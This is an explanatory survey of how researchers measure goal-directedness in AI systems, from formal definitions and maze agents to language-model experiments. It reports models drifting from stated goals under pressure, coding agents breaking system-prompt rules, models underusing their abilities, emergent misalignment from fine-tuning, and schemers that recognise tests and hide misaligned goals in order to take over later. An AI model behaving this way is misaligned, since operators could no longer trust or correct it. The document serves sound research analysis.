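Here ζ₀ is a standard prior that favours simple environments, and D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far ζ departs from it.

Suppose a goal takes 50 bits to describe and the prior D takes 30. If the simplest policy that achieves the goal as well as π does takes 5,000 bits, this goal and prior support a score of 4,920. If that policy takes 90 bits, they support a score of 10. A utility function that rewards following π takes about as many bits to describe as π itself, so it supports a score of about 0.

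A program that tries every policy and uses the best one for a given goal is also short, though running it could take longer than the age of the universe. One version of the definition therefore penalizes computing time and memory as well as length. Kosoy first thought the added penalties were essential, but later found that the version with length alone also makes sense, because no computer can calculate the standard prior exactly.

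The wall-runner would probably score low, since the rule "press right, and jump at obstacles" is short and reaches the wall just as often. The definition would also have trouble distinguishing the wall-runner's candidate goals. Under a prior in which coins are always beside walls, the wall-runner gets as many coins as any agent could. The definition penalizes the use of this prior, but the penalty may be only a few bits.

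Changing the language changes g by at most a constant, but can completely rearrange Legg and Hutter's ranking. This is an advantage for systems with scores in the millions, but a constant of 50 bits would far exceed a score of 10. A high score also might not identify a single goal. Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined priors and utility functions. She later thought her formal statement of this was false, but left open that another version might be true.

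### The maximum entropy measure

Other researchers measure goal-directedness on a single distribution of situations, which whoever uses the measure chooses. The most developed of these measures is *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that the system pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

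To make predictions from a utility function U, they consider every level of success a policy could have. For each level, they take the policy that is as random as possible while achieving it, which avoids assuming that only perfect agents have goals. In a single decision, such a policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected utility and β says how strongly the policy favours better options. The measure is

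MEG(π) = max over m of E[Σ (log m(d) − log(1/n))],

where m ranges over these policies, m(d) is the probability that m gives to the decision the system made, and n is the number of options. The sum covers all the decisions in a run, and E is the average over runs of the system's own policy π.

A mouse that goes towards visible cheese 80 per cent of the time is a simple example. The best prediction gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and its average logarithm is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making MEG negative for a mouse that does worse than chance, if someone wants to tell the two apart.

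If we measure MEG only on ordinary levels, the wall-runner scores the same for the coin as for the wall, because every run that reaches one reaches the other. If we add levels where the coin has been moved, the goal of reaching the wall should predict its behaviour better than the goal of reaching the coin, but MEG provides no way to decide whether to include those levels.

MacDermott and colleagues also admit that two nearly identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores, because a different choice at the start can send them to different places. Suppose two agents follow the same rules everywhere except on the first move. One enters a corridor and takes 100 more steps straight to a coin, choosing the right one of two options at each step. The other enters a room where both agents would wander at random, and stays there for 100 steps. For the goal of reaching the coin, the agent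 in the corridor scores about 101 × 0.69, or 70, while the one in the room scores at most 0.69.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" suggests that measuring maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones that merely predict behaviour well on one distribution. The paper leaves this to future work, and doing it would again raise the question of which interventions to include.

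One of their experiments shows why a goal's difficulty also matters. An agent had to cross a windy grid to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. When the region covered one square, the best policy had a MEG of 37.8 for the reward it was built to maximize. The MEG was lower for larger regions, at 21.4 for two squares, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four. More policies do well on an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal.

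When a small neural network searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves, MEG stayed between 32.1 and 35.4 for all four regions. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the region, so a goal confined to those squares predicted its moves better than the true reward did. A narrow goal can therefore predict behavior better than the true reward on a single distribution, as "reach the coin beside the wall" might if the coin never moved.

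### Policies for random rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that would be easier to compute. They imagine two ways of producing a policy. One is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a reward function at random and find a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

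With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) policies that always take the same action in the same state. If one random reward in a thousand results in a given policy, G is about 1,000 for that policy. Another version uses *sparse* rewards, which are close to zero in most states, because earning them should require planning further ahead.

Xu and Rivera avoid calculating these probabilities directly by training a classifier to predict whether a policy was solved for a random reward or was itself chosen at random. If the classifier gives the random reward a probability of 0.9, G is 0.9/0.1 = 9. They tested this on 10,000 small environments, half with policies solved for a reward and half with random policies. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed where it was, which goal-directed policies did less.

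The wall-runner would probably look goal-directed by this measure, because running right is the best policy for many rewards near the right-hand end. But G does not identify which reward a policy pursues, so it cannot distinguish pursuing the coin from pursuing the wall. It also compares policies within one environment and does not measure whether the same behaviour would continue in another.

Xu and Rivera also tried to apply the idea to a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) of worked mathematics solutions, and others on one or ten random tokens per solution. A classifier using the models' internal activity could usually distinguish the kinds of training, even for models trained on a different set of problems. The kind of training therefore made a detectable difference to the models, but this is much weaker evidence about their goals,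 since a model trained on fewer tokens does not obviously plan further ahead.

A more recent measure, from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, states the goal in the model's instructions, so nobody has to guess it. It scores how fully the model uses its capabilities on each task separately. The tasks involve stacking blocks, so finding out whether a model would use its capabilities as fully on something else means choosing further tasks and measuring the capabilities they require.

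## Language models and agents built on them

People turn a language model into an agent by letting its output trigger actions, such as stacking a block or buying a stock, and adding the results to its next input. They usually state what the agent should achieve in a *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of the input. A new sentence there can give the same model a new goal without further training. Training gives the model tendencies that persist across prompts, such as a preference for short answers.

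A model's goal can come from its prompt or from training, and the family of shifts used in a test determines which kind the test detects. Varying everything except the prompt shows whether the model keeps pursuing the goal stated there. If we also vary the prompt, we learn what the model tends to do regardless of its instructions. Similarly, turning a thermostat's dial shows whether it holds the temperature set on the dial or always holds 20 degrees.

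For an agent built on a language model, distribution shifts include reworded instructions, a longer record of earlier steps and new tools. Rewording is a difficult case because it can change the goal as well as the situation. Suppose a trading agent buys different stocks after someone changes "maximize profits" to "maximize profits and sell everything else". The agent may have failed to keep its old goal, or it may be correctly pursuing a slightly different one.

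### Using abilities for a stated goal

A model can also pursue the stated goal with less than full effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tests for this with blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of around 10 per cent, so it needs several readings to estimate a block's height reliably.

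The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated thousands of towers built from estimates with errors of that size, to estimate how tall the model's towers could have been if it had measured as carefully as before. For example, suppose towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 17, and the model's own towers average 16. The model scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5.

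Researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025, and every one took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote in its reasoning that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The length of the text did not explain the shortfall.

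The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. One model built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with the encouragement, its towers remained far below what its abilities allowed.

A model with a low score may still have a goal. Its developers may have trained it to keep its output short or finish tasks quickly, and taking few measurements would serve those goals. We could test this explanation by adding a tool that returns 20 readings at once. A model that was only avoiding long outputs should then use the extra readings.

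### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied the behaviour and internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a model OpenAI released in 2025. They showed it a grid as text, with one token for each square, and told it to reach a goal square by moving up, down, left or right. The model could see the whole grid at every step, so it did not need to explore or remember where things were.

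Arghal and colleagues generated 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, that ranged from open floors to mazes. The model had ten attempts at each grid, and each attempt was limited to 1.5 times the number of steps in the shortest route. The researchers counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest route. The model made fewer correct moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls. It also made fewer when it was farther from the goal, mainly in the larger grids.

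They then changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. So the model's success probably didn't depend on the goal being in a particular corner, unlike that of some of the maze agents that looked for cheese. These are mild shifts, though, since every transformed grid still had one goal square and the same rules.

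Other grids contained a key, which the model either needed to open a door on the way to the goal or had no use for.

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | Not applicable |

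When there was a door, the model fetched the key and went on to the goal, so it could handle a stated goal that required an intermediate step. When there was no door, it still nearly always reached the goal and made few incorrect moves, but 75 per cent of those incorrect moves took it towards the useless key. When there were two routes, it favoured the one with the key. The small drop in success on those grids could easily be due to chance, since there were only about 100 pairs of runs.

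Langosco and colleagues' game agent also collected useless keys, but it had been trained on a game in which keys were scarce and valuable. Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a tendency from training was competing with the goal in the prompt. "Reach the goal square" still predicts most of the model's moves, but it doesn't explain why the model prefers one of two equally short routes.

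### Comparing the model's activity with its moves

The model might have made wrong moves because it was pursuing the goal with a mistaken picture of the grid. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that make predictions from a model's internal activity. The probes predicted whether each square contained the model, the goal, a wall or open floor.

The better type of probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. It roughly located the agent and the goal, with an average error of less than two squares even in the largest grids, but it recovered the walls poorly. A simpler type, which only computed a weighted sum of activity, was right 39 per cent of the time on grids where the better type was right 76 per cent of the time.

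Arghal and colleagues treated the probe's output as the model's own map of the grid and worked out which moves would be best on it. The model chose a best move on this map 82.5 per cent of the time. Of its moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the map. The researchers concluded that a substantial part of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

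The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. On average across grid sizes, about 87 per cent of the moves were best on the true grid, so the true grid explained the model's behaviour better than the map meant to represent its beliefs. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the true grid. But allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as correct. Some wrong moves would also match an inaccurate map by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid.

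They also trained probes to predict the model's next ten moves from its activity before and after its reasoning. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The earlier activity was more informative for sequences of five or more moves, but the best probe still got all five right only 7.3 per cent of the time. The map's accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 per cent after the reasoning. The reasoning may therefore shift what the model's activity represents from the layout of the grid towards the next move.

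A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To check whether the model used what their probes found, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activity with activity from a grid where they had moved the agent or the goal. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, not when they altered a single layer at the positions the probes had read. Even if the model uses its map, the map alone doesn't reveal its goal.

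### Goal drift over long runs

A model may pursue a stated goal at first but stop after hundreds of steps. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, called this *goal drift* and tested for it with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the model either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock served both goals. The model then received news articles and emails urging the fund towards the other goal, but none directly instructed the model to change its goal.

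Arike and colleagues compared the share of its budget the model spent on the right stocks with and without this pressure. The drift score was the difference, so a drop from 80 per cent without the pressure to 60 per cent with it scored 0.2. With a simple statement of the goal, the four models they tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

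This instruction worked less well when a model had to change course. In another test, the model had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then return to reducing emissions. The longer most models had pursued profits, the less completely they switched back. They were especially likely to keep stocks they should have sold, even when they bought the right new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in these tests, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps.

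The pattern resembles a habit that strengthens with practice, but the model's weights did not change during the run, so any effect of practice had to come from the text in its context, which Arike and colleagues could edit. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long message that repeated one token, most models drifted much less, so length alone was not the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. This suggests that the models were copying patterns in their own past responses, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

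In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several continued to invest in the wrong stocks, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal. In another test, GPT-4o mini had to minimize emissions for 32 steps and then switch to maximizing profits. The newer models replaced it ten steps after the switch was due, and only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced its drift to zero.

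Most of the models recovered after taking over when the task was instead to order patients in an emergency room queue. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the runs also differed in length and in the values at stake. A claim that a model resists drift therefore needs to specify the task and whose earlier actions are in the model's context.

Some apparent drift came from an ambiguous prompt. GPT-5-mini often failed to sell stocks that didn't fit its goal, but it pursued the goal consistently when the prompt included an explicit instruction to use money tied up in existing stocks. The vaguer prompt might have left the goal unclear, so the model's score with that prompt does not show that it had abandoned a goal.

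Menon and colleagues also edited the system prompt halfway through a run, replacing the profit goal with the emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept maximizing profits. They therefore persistently pursued the candidate goal "maximize profits", but not the candidate goal "do what the system prompt currently asks". The Gemini models switched goals in this test but usually followed the user when a user's message contradicted the system prompt, so no simple rule about which text sets the goal covers all these models.

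### When a stated goal conflicts with training

Drift in one direction but not the other can reveal a trained preference. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a rule in the system prompt and 12 programming requests. One rule required the agent to export users' records under an authorized agreement, without removing personal details. Comments in the code urged it to protect privacy instead. In the reverse experiment, the rule required privacy and the comments argued for keeping the details.

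GPT-5 mini broke the first rule on nearly every request with the comments and never without them. Haiku 4.5 also broke it much more often under pressure. Neither model broke the privacy rule often, which suggests that training had given them a preference for privacy that competed with the prompt. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted away from privacy.

However, some of the comments described legal orders. An agent whose goal was to follow its company's wishes might reasonably treat such a comment as evidence that the rule was out of date. This would also explain the asymmetry if the comments in favour of privacy were more convincing than those against it. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of causes was limited. An experiment could separate the explanations by having the same person, with the same authority, issue equally strong orders in both directions.

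The preferences also differed between models. When the prompt favoured speed over security and comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the prompt's rule in every run by the ninth request, while Haiku 4.5 never broke it. So "protect security whatever the prompt requires" is too broad a description, even for models that seem to favour security.

### Tendencies that spread beyond the training examples

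Researchers can give a model a new tendency by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The tendency may then appear in situations very different from those examples. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the best-known case, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models also gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. Later researchers produced the same effect, called *emergent misalignment*, by fine-tuning models on bad medical or financial advice.

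The results are better evidence that a way of behaving has spread to new situations than that such a model is pursuing a single harmful outcome. Insecure code and bad advice would both serve a goal of harming people, but so would helping with harmful requests, and the model may still refuse those when asked directly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) also found that the misalignment was uneven across questions.

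Whether the tendency spreads can depend on how far pre-training has progressed when researchers fine-tune the model. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OLMo3 saved at different points in pre-training. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some versions more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly as pre-training progressed.

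Similar jumps appeared in simpler tests. One test gave the model arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. Continuing the pattern would give 4, but the correct answer is 8. The largest version of OLMo3 got 81 per cent of such questions right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests remained stable.

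These jumps do not seem to be just noise from individual training steps, because one further step hardly changed the model's answers, and averaging five neighbouring versions reduced the jumps without removing them. Wen and colleagues think that general methods and shallow patterns compete for the model's limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which prevails. Whatever causes the jumps, someone who tests how one saved version generalizes cannot assume the next will generalize the same way.

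Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found more regularity when they fine-tuned five finished models. They trained them to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. If p is the rate on the training subject and q is the rate on another subject, then approximately

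Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p),

where α and β are constants for that pair of subjects. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, a model that gave unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe repair advice about 31 per cent of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84 per cent, the repair rate would rise to 50 per cent.

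The same line fitted different models fairly well, but not equally well. When models were trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports and tested on medicine, the slope β was only 0.16 for a version of OLMo3, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along its line, so unsafe advice became less common on other subjects only because it became less common on the training subject. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope, so unsafe advice spread less. Excessive flattery, however, spread almost completely whichever layers were trained.

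Mukherjee and colleagues' results don't contradict the jumps in OLMo3, because Mukherjee and colleagues compared ways of fine-tuning finished models, while Wen and colleagues compared unfinished versions of one model. The line also has to be measured separately for each pair of subjects, so an observer cannot use it to predict what will happen on an untested subject.

### Policies that depend on context

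A model might have learned several policies, with the context determining which one it follows. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a model. They put the label A or B in front of multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned a small model on responses from two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. Each response begins with the character's name, and after this training the model responded as each character about half the time.

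The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of name. The model came to respond as Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on the same questions labelled B. Training on questions labelled B instead led the model to respond as Bob.

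A simple model explains this. Let policy i have weight wᵢ and average reward rᵢ, and let r̄ be the average reward of the whole mixture. If training changes only the weights, it pushes up the score that determines wᵢ at a rate of

wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5, and on questions labelled A Alice earns 0.6 and Bob earns 0. The average is 0.3, so the push is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15 for Alice and −0.15 for Bob. Bob's weight eventually approaches zero. Training contains no questions labelled B, so how either character would answer them has no effect on the weights.

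Barzdukas and colleagues extended the method to tasks labeled with different years. Training the model on tasks labeled 2025 improved its performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks labeled 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on the 2027 tasks. The researchers designed these failures, so the experiments show that they are possible, but not how often ordinary training produces them. Similar failures occurred when the researchers replaced the labels with two real sets of questions, and when the characters differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese.

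Policies like these are hard to reconcile with the idea that a system has one goal that persists across situations. The model trained on A keeps trying to answer correctly when we change the questions, but stops when we also change the label. We could describe its goal as answering correctly when the label is A, but any claim about a goal can be made to fit the behavior by adding conditions. Saying that it has no goal would ignore its competent answers to new questions under label A.

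It seems better to judge pursuit separately within each context, as psychologists do when they call a rat's response goal-directed in one setting and habitual in another. The claim "In context A, the model tries to answer correctly" is informative if it holds for many questions and wordings that nobody used to define the context. Such a claim may be enough to predict behaviour in that context, but not in a new one, because neither character's behaviour under a familiar label shows what the model would do under an unfamiliar one.

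### Several motivations for the same training record

Even if a model has a single motivation, it may not be possible to tell which one from its training record. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the principle that training strengthens patterns inside a model that produce behaviour that gets them selected. With Alice and Bob, researchers could see which pattern training had strengthened because each response began with a name. An ordinary model's responses have no such label, and if two patterns produce equally successful behaviour, selection based on behaviour alone favours them equally.

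The post uses this principle to compare several predictions about powerful AI systems. A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or wants training to select it, and so does whatever training rewards. A *schemer* has a different long-term goal and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. A third kind of system has a collection of context-specific tendencies that happen to work well together in training. All three could produce the same highly rewarded behaviour, so observing more of that behaviour would not show which kind a system is.

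Models with different motivations could behave identically in training but very differently once people started using them. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* thought that a fitness-seeker would more likely than not behave much as it had in training, while a misaligned schemer would be the kind most likely to try to take over. Training can still make some motivations more likely than others even if they produce identical behaviour in training, for example because some are easier to learn. But judging how much more likely requires assumptions beyond the record of rewards.

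*From personas to intentions* argues that most existing work on models' personas describes their behaviour in familiar situations and does not look for evidence that distinguishes competing motivations. One natural way to get that evidence is to test a model in a situation where good behaviour would no longer earn reward or help the model get selected. A fitness-seeker, which behaves well only for those benefits, would lose its reason to do so, whereas a model that cared about the intended outcome would keep pursuing it. But a fitness-seeker that did not recognize the change would behave as before.

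A schemer poses the opposite problem, because it might recognize a test and behave well to avoid being caught. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can often distinguish artificial tests from real use. An observer testing such a model may learn only how it behaves when tested, much as an observer who always used label A would see only Alice's correct answers.

A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges an important omission in the original account, which does not cover how reflection and deliberation might change a system's motivations. A system could leave training with a loose collection of tendencies and later, while working out how they fit together, settle on an outcome it had never consistently pursued.
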